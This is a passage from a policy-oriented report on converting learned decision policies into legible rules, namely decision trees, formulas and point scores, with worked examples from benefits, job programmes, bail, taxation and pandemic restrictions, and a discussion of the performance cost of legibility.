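The weight is calculated as if every mistake were the worst possible one. This is exact when there are only two actions, but it can exaggerate the stakes when there is a third, terrible action that no reasonable tree would choose. If the objective leaves out the harm of homelessness, VIPER will also give the 10 urgent cases little weight. Some training methods don't produce action values, so VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. An official should ask whether the analyst used action values or these log probabilities, because a network can give one action a very high probability even when little depends on the choice.

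Bastani and colleagues also proved that fidelity can rank two policies in the wrong order. Their proof uses what is in effect a corridor, with a large prize behind a door near the left end and an almost equally large prize at the right end. The best policy is to walk left and go through the door. A rule of always walking left agrees with this policy at every step but one, but it misses the door and wins nothing. Always walking right wins nearly as much as the best policy, even though it agrees with it at only one step.

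The same paper relates the tree's loss in performance to the value of its actions. In each situation that the tree reaches, the value of its action can be subtracted from the value of the learned policy's action. The sum of these differences over a run equals, on average, exactly the performance that the tree loses.

Weighting made the trees much smaller. On a version of the video game Pong simplified to seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, VIPER matched the network's perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER needed only 127 nodes to score 20, so the last point required a tree about six times as large. A tree with 769 nodes is hard for a person to read, but the researchers mainly wanted trees that a computer could check.

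A decision tree can match nearly all of a network's actions and still perform worse. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained decision trees to copy the networks that steer a team of five simulated drones. The trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions. The networks captured all three targets in 48.2% of runs, whereas a probabilistic model of the trees gave a rate of 43.8%. Some of that gap may come from approximations in the model. The two results for collisions differed by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because few mismatches happened when drones were close to colliding.

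Fidelity alone could not have predicted either result. Farooq and Iqbal show that the risk of an accident under the network exceeds the risk under the tree by at most the mismatch rate times the number of steps. With a mismatch rate of 0.021 and 200 steps, that limit is 4.2, which is too loose to be useful because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. An agency that hears "98% fidelity" from a vendor should ask for the tree's own performance and a list of the cases where the tree and the network disagree.

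### Optimising the tree directly

Distillation can also fail because the learned policy is a poor one for a small tree to imitate. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a tree performs badly when it can't approximate the policy well. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPOT* that this happens because a small tree has only a few questions, and imitating a complex policy may use them up on reproducing choices that earn little reward. The best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network, in which case it makes sense to search for that tree directly, without imitating the network.

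One way to do this is to train the tree by trial and error, as researchers train neural networks. This is difficult because training works through many small adjustments, and a small shift in a tree's threshold usually changes no decision. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that addresses this problem. The tree gives hard yes-or-no answers when it acts, but the training program treats those answers as smooth when it calculates how to adjust the thresholds. A neural network helps to estimate values during training but is not part of the finished rule.

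SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, counting leaves. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, they reached the maximum score of 500, while distilled trees scored 446 with a depth of 5 and 476 with a depth of 8. On Pendulum, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, SYMPOL scored −323, the distilled trees −1,251 and −854 respectively, and a neural network −191. On one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, distillation did at least as well as SYMPOL. Distillation used a simplified form of DAgger, though Marton and colleagues report that VIPER does about as well when the trees are small.

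All the small trees failed at LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently. SYMPOL scored −57 and the network 241. Training a tree directly therefore avoids the performance lost in copying a network, but not the performance lost because a small tree has few questions.

SPOT, which Xiong and his co-authors published in October 2025, searches for the tree mathematically. It starts with a tree and calculates the value of every situation when that tree is followed. It then looks for the tree whose actions lead to the situations with the highest values, and repeats both steps. To avoid trying every possible tree, it divides them into groups, calculates the most that any tree in a group could achieve, and discards groups that cannot beat the best tree found so far.

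One of its results shows how readable a small tree can be. A tiger chases an antelope around a grid of 25 squares, which gives 625 possible situations, and a tree of depth 3 covers them all with eight rules. In open areas, for instance, the tiger moves up or down depending on how high on the grid it is. The depth-3 tree scored 0.84 on a normalised scale, and a depth-4 tree scored 0.92.

Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT only with OMDT, an earlier exact method. Vos and Verwer, who introduced OMDT in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), had argued that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. SPOT did better than OMDT on most of the nine tasks, but its results depended on where the search began. On one network-protocol task, it scored about −0.01 from a random start and 0.64 from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes.

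SPOT's mathematical guarantee is also limited. The program can find the best tree at each step, but the proof that the whole procedure reaches the optimum assumes that some tree of the allowed size performs as well as the best possible policy. In that case, choosing a legible tree loses no performance. The guarantee does not cover the case an official is more likely to face, where every small tree falls somewhat short.

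Exact methods also need a complete list of situations and the probability of moving from each one to every other. That is feasible for a grid with a tiger on it, but much harder for a hardship fund, where the probabilities describe how people behave. Distillation needs only a simulation and a policy to copy, and it can be faster. According to Xiong and his co-authors, OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER on noughts and crosses.

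### Trees fitted to programme data

Governments often have records of a past programme instead of a simulation. Economists use such records to fit policy trees. They first estimate how well each person would do under each option, then search all trees of a given depth for the one with the best average result. This method doesn't imitate a network, and errors don't compound because each person receives only one decision.

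Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, applied the method to 64,262 people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The tree assigned each person to one of several programmes, such as a computer course, a vocational course or help with job search, or to no programme. It could use age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. The researchers measured success as months in work during the 31 months after the programme began, and tested the trees on people they had not used to build them.

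| Rule | Average months in work | Link between assignment and sex or nationality (0 = none, 1 = complete) |
|---|---|---|
| What caseworkers actually did | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Best programme for each person, by the full model | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |
| Tree that may use sex and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree without sex and nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Fairness-adjusted tree | 17.88 | 0.077 |

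The trees' apparent advantage of more than three months over the caseworkers rests on an unfair comparison. The caseworkers had limited places and left about three-quarters of people without a programme, while the trees put everyone on a course as if places were free. It is more useful to compare the trees with the simplest rule, sending everyone on a computer course, which gives 17.87 months. The tree without sex and nationality adds about 0.01 months to that, or a few hours of work per person. The full model adds about nine days, and even that is probably too high, since the same estimates seem to be used both to choose each person's programme and to evaluate the choice. An official with these figures should ask whether the tree improves on the one-sentence rule enough to be worth having.

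Simplifying the policy also made group differences worse. The full model's assignments were only weakly linked to sex and nationality (0.097). The link was much stronger for the tree's assignments (0.266), even though the tree used neither, because age, earnings and degrees differ between the groups and served as proxies. When the researchers looked at later employment instead, leaving out sex and nationality made the assignments less equal than including them.

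The adjusted tree removes most of the link by comparing each person's earnings with those of their own group (Swiss women, say, or foreign men) and splitting on the person's rank in that group. Bearth and colleagues then translate the ranks back into francs, giving each group its own cut-offs. The published tree opens with questions about sex and nationality, and two people with the same age, earnings and qualifications can end up on different courses. This might surprise the people the tree governs, and some courts might call it direct discrimination.

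When many people share exactly the same value, the adjusted tree sends a set percentage of them one way and draws lots for the rest. The paper calls this tree interpretable, but it is not fully legible by this report's definition, because a person on the threshold cannot work out their result from the text.

The averages are nearly identical, but some individuals' outcomes change a lot. The fairness adjustment left about 90 per cent of people no better or worse off on average than under the unadjusted tree, while 577 people lost and 595 gained. The 185 who lost most could expect about two fewer months in work.

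### How much size buys

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison between trees and the networks they copy. Ringer and Tokic distilled ten trained networks into trees and scored both on standard control tasks. The table shows seven of their results, each followed by its reported spread. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

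| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Swimmer (propel a jointed body) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander with continuous controls | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah (make a two-legged robot run) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
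| Walker2D (make a robot walk) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

These trees were large, and Ringer and Tokic allowed each one up to 1,024 leaves. They do not list the size of every tree, but say that the CartPole tree grew far larger than necessary and the MountainCar tree never passed 340 leaves.

On several tasks the tree scored almost as well as the network. On HalfCheetah it kept only 56 per cent of the network's score, and on Walker2D less than half. Both tasks require continuous control of several joints at once, and a tree can give only as many different responses as it has leaves. A tree has the same difficulty with a public rule that pays out in proportion to need, which is usually better written as a formula. A bigger tree can perform better, but it is harder to understand. Bastani and his co-authors used a tree of 9,757 nodes to come within about 4 per cent of the score of their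 own HalfCheetah network, which was weaker than the one above.

The LunarLander tree beat the network it came from. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network had overfitted, learning quirks of its training runs that the simpler tree left out. But the network scored only 149, while Marton and her co-authors' network reached 241 on the same task. When a tree beats its source, the source was probably not the best policy available. An agency that measured its loss against such a network would conclude that making the policy legible did not reduce performance.

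Ringer and Tokic then prune the trees. Their best method counts how often the tree uses each node, removes the least-used ones, runs the tree again, and keeps the cut only if the score stays above a set minimum. The rerun matters because some rarely used branches are crucial, like the one for the 10 urgent tenants. For CartPole, the tree shrank from eight leaves to six with no loss in performance.

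In these results, performance fell and then partly recovered as the trees shrank. On LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237, one with 116 leaves scored 138, and one with 32 leaves scored 206. The spreads are wide, from about 90 to 165 points, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the 32-leaf tree's score suggests that SYMPOL's small trees failed on the original task partly because its search missed better ones. An agency should try several sizes and methods before concluding that a short rule cannot work.

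### How large a tree people can use

Researchers call trees of very different sizes "interpretable". *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) uses trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes to run a home heat pump. The trees use four inputs: the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. The method adds decision nodes only where the tree differs most from the network. In a two-week test, the larger trees came close to the network's results.

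Farooq and Iqbal also call their drone trees interpretable, though each has about 1,800 decision nodes. As with the benefits tree with 2,000 branches, a reader can trace one decision (here in at most 15 questions) but not understand the whole rule, and Farooq and Iqbal do not expect anyone to. For audits, they suggest extracting the branches that lead to likely collisions, which gives pieces of 8 to 15 nodes. This helps an inspector looking for one kind of danger, but it would not help a claimant whose plans lead to distant parts of the tree.

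The number of nodes is only a rough guide to how hard a tree is to use. Van Puyvelde and colleagues assume that fewer nodes make a tree easier to interpret. Ringer and Tokic count leaves instead, but note that a larger tree with clear questions may be more readable than a smaller one with obscure questions, and they call for studies with users. The drone trees reached 97.9% fidelity when the researchers gave them 50 specially designed facts to choose from, including the randomness of a drone's recent movements, but only 78.2% with the raw observations alone. People designing a public rule have less freedom to add such facts, because a claimant has to know the answer to every question.

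A sensible starting limit for a rule that citizens apply themselves is eight leaves, or three questions. A tree of that size fits on half a page, and readers can quickly see how each change in circumstances would affect the result. Sixteen leaves may be manageable if the questions reuse a few familiar facts. At 32 leaves, most people could still trace their own case and an adviser could learn the whole tree, but few claimants could plan around it. A larger tree is in effect a tool for looking up individual results. These limits are a judgement based on the structure of trees, and the results of a trial with users should take precedence.

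### What to check before adopting a tree

An analyst should first check whether the tree's questions are stable. When two facts separate the cases almost equally well, a few extra records can change which one CART puts at the top, and every question below may change with it. Marton and co-authors found that this instability made trees hard to train, and the heat-pump researchers fixed each upper question before training the lower ones for the same reason. Fixing the questions steadies the training but does not show that they are the right ones. An analyst can test this by refitting the tree on many random samples of the records. If the trees look different but nearly every person gets the same result from each, the agency can choose the one that is easiest to explain. If many people's results change from tree to tree, the data do not clearly support one rule, and the agency should not claim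 that they do.

Proxies are easier to find in a tree than in a network, because anyone can read the tree's questions. Marton and colleagues describe a simulated agent that learned to cross a room to a goal while avoiding lava, and succeeded every time. Its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into the lava, which happened to lead to the goal in that room. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. A benefits rule could fail in the same way if it relied on a postcode that happened to track need in the year the data covered. Reading the questions will not reveal every proxy, as the Swiss trees show, so the analyst should also compare the tree's results for each group with those of the learned policy.

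Thresholds also need a reason. A fitting program puts them wherever the training cases divide, so a tree may treat people earning just above 27,413 francs differently from those earning just below, even though nothing special happens at that figure. The agency should round the number and run the tree again. If performance hardly changes, the round number is better. If performance drops sharply, the original threshold may reflect a few unusual cases in the data. Even with a round number, a difference of one franc can still decide which course a person gets.

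Finally, it is possible to prove things about a tree's behavior that are very difficult to prove about a network's. Bastani and his co-authors had a 31-node tree for a simple version of Pong that scored perfectly in all its test runs. A program then searched every permitted starting position and found one where the paddle could miss, with the ball near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree, ran the search again, and proved that the revised tree never loses.

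A benefits agency could search its tree in the same way for any claimant who would get less by reporting greater need. It could also calculate how much each claimant's details would have to change to alter the result, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. This calculation took under three seconds per case for the 769-node Pong tree. For a comparable network, four cases took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes, and the fifth was still running after an hour.

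## Turning a learned policy into a formula or a point score

A formula can set an amount that changes gradually, which a decision tree can only approximate in steps. A point score is a simpler kind of formula for yes-or-no decisions. It adds whole-number points for a few facts, and the answer is yes when the total passes a threshold. An analyst can fit either one to a learned policy's actions or to records of past cases.

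### Searching for a formula

In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of an equation and the computer finds the constants. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes PySR, a free program that does this by a kind of selective breeding:

1. Fill a population with short random formulas.
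2. Draw a few of them at random and copy one, usually the one that fits the data best.
3. Alter the copy at random, for example by changing a plus sign to a times sign or by swapping parts with another formula, and put it back in place of the oldest formula.
4. After many such changes, simplify every formula and adjust its constants to fit the data as closely as possible.
5. Save the best-fitting formula found so far at each length, then return to step 2.

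PySR normally measures a formula's length by counting its constants, variables and operations, so 0.4 × (900 − income) has a length of five. Users can change how much each of these counts. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its users find easiest to interpret, and that a function familiar to a particle physicist may look very strange to someone who studies fluids. For a public rule, an analyst could forbid powers and logarithms or make them count for more than additions.

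An analyst distils a policy by using situations and the network's actions in them as data. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) randomly sampled situations from a network's training, ran PySR on them and obtained formulas of various lengths. The formulas used only basic arithmetic, because more elaborate functions made them longer without noticeably improving their performance.

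The search produces a list, and somebody has to choose from it. Suppose a network sets monthly housing payments in pounds, and PySR returns these invented formulas:

| Formula | Length | Error (first formula = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.4 × (900 − income) | 5 | 20 |
| 0.4 × (900 − income) + 60 × children | 9 | 16 |
| 0.4 × (900 − income) + 60 × children + rent × rent / 5,000 | 15 | 12 |

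PySR has three settings for picking one of these formulas. The first picks the formula with the lowest error, which here is the last one. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains the other two. "Score" picks the formula with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per added symbol. Here the falls are about 0.40, 0.06 and 0.05, so it picks the second formula. "Best" uses the same measure but considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times the lowest, so it picks the third. The choice of software setting would therefore determine whether the rule takes children into account.

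None of the three settings measures performance. When *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) distilled learned training methods with PySR, the closest-fitting formula consistently worked better than the compromise between fit and length. But a close fit is not always necessary. *Symbolic Distillation for Learned TCP Congestion Control* (2022) reports formulas for managing internet traffic that often outperformed the networks they came from. The list of formulas is usually short enough for an agency to test them all in simulation and see what performance is available at each length.

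The agency should also test extreme cases. The second formula gives a household with an income of £1,000 a payment of −£40, so the published text would have to state that payments never fall below zero.

### Formulas and programs written by language models

Random changes produce many useless formulas, and a language model can suggest more sensible ones. According to *SymbolicLM* (2026), most recent systems use the model to propose candidates and leave much of the searching and fitting to other software.

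*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of equation discovery a language model should do, using 74 physics equations and seven harder problems. Models that wrote the formulas were nearly perfect on familiar scientific relations but failed badly on unusual ones, such as an equation for bacterial growth. Results were less stable when models judged which formulas to keep. It worked best to have the model choose the variables and operations to search over, while PySR searched for formulas and numerical tests determined which ones to keep. This approach also needed less than a twentieth of the language-model processing of fully model-driven systems.

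The failure on unusual equations matters for public rules because no textbook contains the formula for a learned policy. A model asked to express a benefits policy as a formula might return a familiar one regardless of what the policy does.

Language models can also write a rule without any network to copy. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, had a small OpenAI model write short programs that rank the projects. The city then funds them in order, skipping any it can no longer afford. The search kept programs that satisfied voters and penalised those that fell below a minimum level of fairness. One program used this formula:

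priority = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost/budget)

A project that 64 per cent of voters approve and that would take 60 per cent of the budget gets a priority of √0.64/(1 + 0.6) = 0.50. One with 36 per cent approval that would take 10 per cent of the budget gets √0.36/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.55, so it goes first. Anyone comfortable with square roots can also work out the general effect of cost. A project that would use the whole budget has its priority halved, so it needs four times the approval of one that costs almost nothing to reach the same priority.

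The model also wrote a description of this program, incorrectly calling it a geometric mean of the approval rate and the cost-to-budget proportion. Taken literally, that means multiplying the two and taking the square root, which would favour expensive projects, but the program favours cheaper ones. A city therefore could not safely publish the description in place of the formula.

Thach and colleagues tested their rules on real votes from North America and Europe. In 225 large votes, the rules achieved 81 per cent of the greatest possible satisfaction, measured by the money spent on projects each voter approved, and scored 0.90 out of 1 for fairness to groups of like-minded voters. The best established fair method, topped up to spend the leftover money, achieved 80 per cent and 0.93. Funding projects in order of popularity achieved 97 per cent but only 0.69. The new rules therefore gave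 voters only slightly more satisfaction than the best fair method and were somewhat less fair. When the researchers counted projects instead of money, an existing human-written rule gave almost the same satisfaction as the new rules and was fairer.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response*, applied a similar search to a simulated hospital. The programs could set only a fixed list of things, such as bonuses and capacity, so that an auditor could check them line by line. Compared with a profit-seeking policy, the best program halved patient rejections, stopped staff from billing patients as sicker than they were, and kept about three-quarters of the funds. However, one of the starting programs had already stopped the false billing, and the search failed when it started from only neutral programs. The search could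 also adjust some constants governing how the simulated staff behaved, which no real administrator can set.

Programs can outperform trained networks. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models improve simple programs for 27 control tasks by testing and revising them. The best language model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.656 for networks trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Those networks were small and had at most a million practice steps per task, so they were not an especially strong baseline. The scores do not measure how readable the programs are. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limited its scheduling programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, even though deeper ones can perform better.

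### A point score for bail

US judges decide whether to set bail or release a defendant on a promise to return to court. Many defendants cannot pay bail and wait for trial in jail. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) built a point score for the judge's decision from 165,000 non-violent cases that a large city's prosecutors brought between 2010 and 2015. Under the law there, judges were to consider whether defendants would return to court, but not whether they were dangerous.

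The method is called select-regress-and-round:

1. **Select.** Add facts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the prediction, until reaching a set limit. For bail, the researchers skipped this step and used two facts already known to predict missed court dates: age and the number of dates missed before.
2. **Regress.** Fit a logistic regression, which gives each fact a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability.
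3. **Round.** Rescale the weights so that the largest equals the maximum number of points, then round each to a whole number.

With weights of 1.2, 0.75 and −0.3 and a maximum of 3 points, for example, the points are 3, 2 and −1. A fact with a weight of 0.1 would round to zero and drop out of the rule. For bail, the maximum was 10 points:

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
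| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | 4 or more | 10 |

Under one version of the rule, the judge releases everyone who scores below 10.5. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the judge sets bail. With the same record at 26, she would score 10 and be released.

At this threshold, nobody needs to add up points. The rule releases everyone who has never missed a court date, those aged 26 or over who have missed one, those aged 31 or over who have missed two, and everyone aged 51 or over. The last part may surprise people, because a 55-year-old would be released even after missing ten court dates. This is much easier to notice in the written rule than in the points table, so an agency should write out what its score does before adopting it.

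Judges had released 69 per cent of defendants without bail, and defendants missed court in 13.3 per cent of all cases. Jung and colleagues estimate that under the rule, judges would release 84 per cent without bail, and defendants would miss court in 13.6 per cent of cases. Over 165,000 cases, that would mean about 25,000 more defendants released without bail and 500 more missed court appearances, or one extra missed appearance for every 50 additional defendants released.

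The researchers also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000), on 64 facts about each defendant and case. They estimated that the two-fact score did almost exactly as well as the forest when both released the same share of defendants.

These are estimates because nobody knows what would have happened if the judge had followed the rule in cases where they differed. If a judge set bail for a man whom the rule would release, the records don't show whether he would have returned to court after release. The researchers used the actual outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's prediction from the recorded facts where they differed.

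This works only if judges' decisions are unrelated to risk among defendants with the same recorded facts. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. It fails if, say, judges set bail for people who seemed evasive in court. Those people would be riskier than their records suggest, and the rule would look safer than it is.

Jung and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways. First, they repeated the estimate separately for each judge's cases. It stayed at roughly 12 to 14 per cent, even for judges who agreed with the rule nearly 80 per cent of the time. Second, they recalculated the estimate assuming a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and could double or halve the odds of missing court. The estimate typically moved by about half a percentage point, or by about one point if the trait tripled the odds. Both shifts are larger than the 0.3-point difference between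 the rule and the judges, so the safest conclusion is that missed appearances would stay about the same. The finding that the rule matches the random forest is probably more reliable, because a hidden trait would distort both estimates in much the same way.

### Why short scores do well

The bail result is better than an agency should usually expect. Jung and colleagues also tested their method on 22 public datasets, for tasks such as approving credit and diagnosing heart disease, and limited each score to five facts, each worth between −3 and 3 points. They measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. For bail, AUC would be the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who missed court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and perfect ranking gives 100 per cent.

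On average, the short scores ranked 87 per cent of pairs correctly, and random forests using every available fact ranked 92 per cent correctly. The short scores did about as well as ordinary logistic regression on all the facts, and matched the accuracy of SLIM, a more elaborate method that searches for the best whole-number points and ran for up to six hours per score. The researchers left out tasks such as image recognition, which people could not plausibly learn to do from the given facts, so the comparison covers only problems where a short score might work.

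Their explanation is that a yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. Dropping facts and rounding weights adds some error to every score, but the error changes the decision only for cases near the threshold. If the scores and the errors both follow bell curves, then

AUC of short score = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of full score) / √(1 + γ))

Φ is the function that turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the full scores among people with the same outcome. If the full score has an AUC of 90 per cent and γ is 0.5, the short score still has an AUC of 85 per cent. Across the 22 datasets, γ averaged 0.22, which would reduce an AUC of 90 per cent to about 88 per cent.

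The researchers could only measure that γ is small; the formula does not explain why. Their full scores also came from a regression that adds up weighted facts, so γ leaves out any gain a random forest gets from how facts matter in combination. The argument also does not apply to rules that set amounts. If simplifying a formula makes a payment £20 too low, the claimant loses £20 however far she is from any threshold.

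### Tax brackets and pandemic rules from the AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) produces a rule that people can already read, an ordinary schedule of tax brackets. In its simulation, four or ten artificial people gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and each learns to earn as much as possible with as little effort as possible. At the start of each tax year, a neural network uses data on the economy to set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Someone who earns 50 coins pays the first rate on 9 coins, the second on the next 30 and the third on the last 11.

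Anyone can calculate this year's tax, but the network sets the rates for next year. In one version of the economy, the rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. The pattern changed with the map and the number of people, and Zheng, Trott and colleagues say the economies are too complex to explain the schedules intuitively. A government could publish one year's schedule as a fixed rule that people can understand, but it would need to test that schedule separately, because the reported results come from a network that could change the rates every year.

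With four people, the network's taxes scored 8 per cent higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez on one measure of welfare, and 12 per cent higher on another, equality multiplied by productivity. With ten people, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The researchers do not consider the results ready for real tax policy.

A language model can set the tax brackets instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model's schedule raised simulated welfare 93 per cent above the level under actual US tax rates. Trying small changes to the rates raised it by 114 per cent, so the model had not found the best schedule.

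For their next project, on COVID-19, several of the same researchers made the policy itself easier to read. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, trained a policy to choose among ten levels of restrictions for each US state and Washington, D.C. They used a log-linear form:

score of level j = constant for this state and level + sum of (weight of each fact for level j × value of that fact)

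probability of level j = exp(score of level j) / sum of exp(score) over all ten levels

The facts include infections, vaccinations and unemployment. If only two levels were available and they scored 2 and 1, the policy would choose the first with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73 per cent. The form is called log-linear because the logarithm of the odds between any two levels is a weighted sum of the facts. If a fact's weight is 0.5 higher for level 8 than for level 3, each extra unit of that fact multiplies the odds of level 8 over level 3 by about 1.65, whatever the other facts are.

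The researchers could therefore see from the weights that more infections pushed the policy towards stricter levels, and more recoveries and vaccinations towards looser ones. The passage of time alone also loosened it. The researchers suggest that a user might want to limit this effect, since the date is less informative about an epidemic than health data are.

However, readable weights do not make the policy a legible rule. It has roughly 100 weights and 510 state constants, and it gives a probability for each restriction level, so two states with identical facts and constants could get different restrictions. Before publishing it, an agency would at least have to make it always choose the most probable level, then test it again.

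In simulation, the policy improved welfare in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions and raised national welfare by 4.7 per cent compared with what governments did. It imposed stricter rules early and relaxed them sooner, with fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. A second policy, for federal payments, spent about $35 billion instead of $630 billion. Trott and colleagues compared these policies with real ones, not with a neural network, so their results do not show how much performance the log-linear form lost.

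The gains also depend on the simulator. It explained 54 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 35 per cent of the variation in deaths in the 2021 data, which the researchers had not used to build it. They assumed that infections never cross state lines and that a given level of restrictions always has the same effect, even after a year of public fatigue. They also built the simulator with data from all of 2020, although the policy began making decisions in March of that year. For the welfare measure, they assumed that each state's actual choices revealed how it weighed deaths against economic output. Most of the gains remained when the researchers varied the effects of restrictions on infection and unemployment. They do not endorse using the policies in practice.

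### When to use a formula, a score or a tree

A formula suits a rule that sets an amount, especially when a small change in the facts should change the amount only slightly. If a benefit is set at 0.4 × (900 − income), a family that earns £1 more loses 40p of it. With a decision tree that has a threshold at £600, earning £1 more could cost the family £100 in benefit, which gives people just below the threshold a reason to turn down work.

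A point score suits a yes-or-no decision that depends on many considerations, none of them decisive. For example, a rule to act when at least three of five facts are present takes a few lines as a checklist. The equivalent decision tree has 20 leaves, because it needs a separate leaf for each sequence of answers that settles the decision.

A tree works better than a point score when one fact changes the meaning of another. If savings should count against an applicant unless she is saving for a wheelchair, the first question in the tree can be whether she is. A tree is also better when one fact should decide the outcome, because in a point score a good result on one fact can make up for a bad one on another. The score that ranks US patients for donated lungs is meant to work this way, but this is also why the bail rule releases a 55-year-old with ten missed court dates. A court that disliked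 that result could add one question before the score.

Arithmetic makes a rule harder to use. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) gives every item on its medical checklists one point, because unequal weights require more mental arithmetic and often a calculator. The bail score only requires adding two small numbers, which most adults can do. The square root in the budgeting formula will put off some readers, and the 22nd power in the fund formula will put off nearly everyone. Software can do the calculation, but people then have to trust the software. A printed table of results helps if the formula uses only one or two facts.

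A formula can also include a threshold without producing a sudden jump. Xie and colleagues' system found a formula for battery life that contains an absolute value, which describes two straight lines that meet at a point. A benefits agency could publish a rule of that shape as two sentences, one for incomes below the point and one for incomes above it.

Many public rules need both a short tree to decide who qualifies and a formula to set how much each person gets. The internet-traffic example similarly used different formulas for different network conditions. An analyst distilling a benefits policy should fit eligibility and amounts separately, because a single formula for both will usually be longer than the tree and formula combined.

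## Measuring what legibility costs

Once an agency has rewritten a learned policy as a tree, a formula or a score, it can calculate how much performance it would give up by adopting the simpler text. The price of legibility is

price = V(reference policy) − V(best legible rule)

where V is performance in stated units. Suppose a city's hardship fund prevents 100 evictions a year under its present rule. A neural network would prevent 140, and the best short tree that the analysts can find would prevent 134. The price is then 6 evictions a year. That is 4.3 per cent of the network's performance (6/140), but 15 per cent of the gain that the network offers over the present rule (6/40).

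The cost of a comprehensible rule can be a small share of total profit but a much larger share of the profit that targeting adds. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, used data from a retailer that had mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of about 177,000 customers. A neural network that chose whom to mail would have earned $3.03 per customer, and mailing everyone would have earned $2.42. The best three-condition rule that Zhang found, which fits in one sentence, would have earned 23 cents less than the network. Zhang reports this "cost of explanation" as 7.5 per cent of profits, but it is 38 per cent of the 61 cents that the network would have added to mailing everyone.

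### Which figure to publish

The agency should first report the loss as a share of the gain, because it is deciding whether to replace its present rule. The loss as a share of performance also depends on which tenants are counted. If the city counted every tenant at risk who stayed housed, including 800 who would have stayed anyway, the three rules would score 900, 940 and 934. The loss would shrink to 0.6 per cent of performance, although the same six households would lose their homes. It would still be 15 per cent of the gain.

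But when there is little to gain, the share of the gain lost can make a trivial loss look serious. If the present rule prevented 138 evictions a year and the legible rule 139, the city would lose half of the available gain, but this would mean only one more eviction a year. Readers need both percentages to tell these situations apart, and they need the number of additional evictions to judge whether either loss matters.

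The choice of baseline also matters, as a study of wind power illustrates. Wind farms in Belgium pay a charge when their output differs from what they sold in advance, and they can reduce it by cutting output when the grid has a surplus. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this for an offshore farm, then distilled it into a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and heat maps for some pairs of inputs. The table shows average costs in a simulation based on six months of real data.

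| Controller | Cost (€ per megawatt per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
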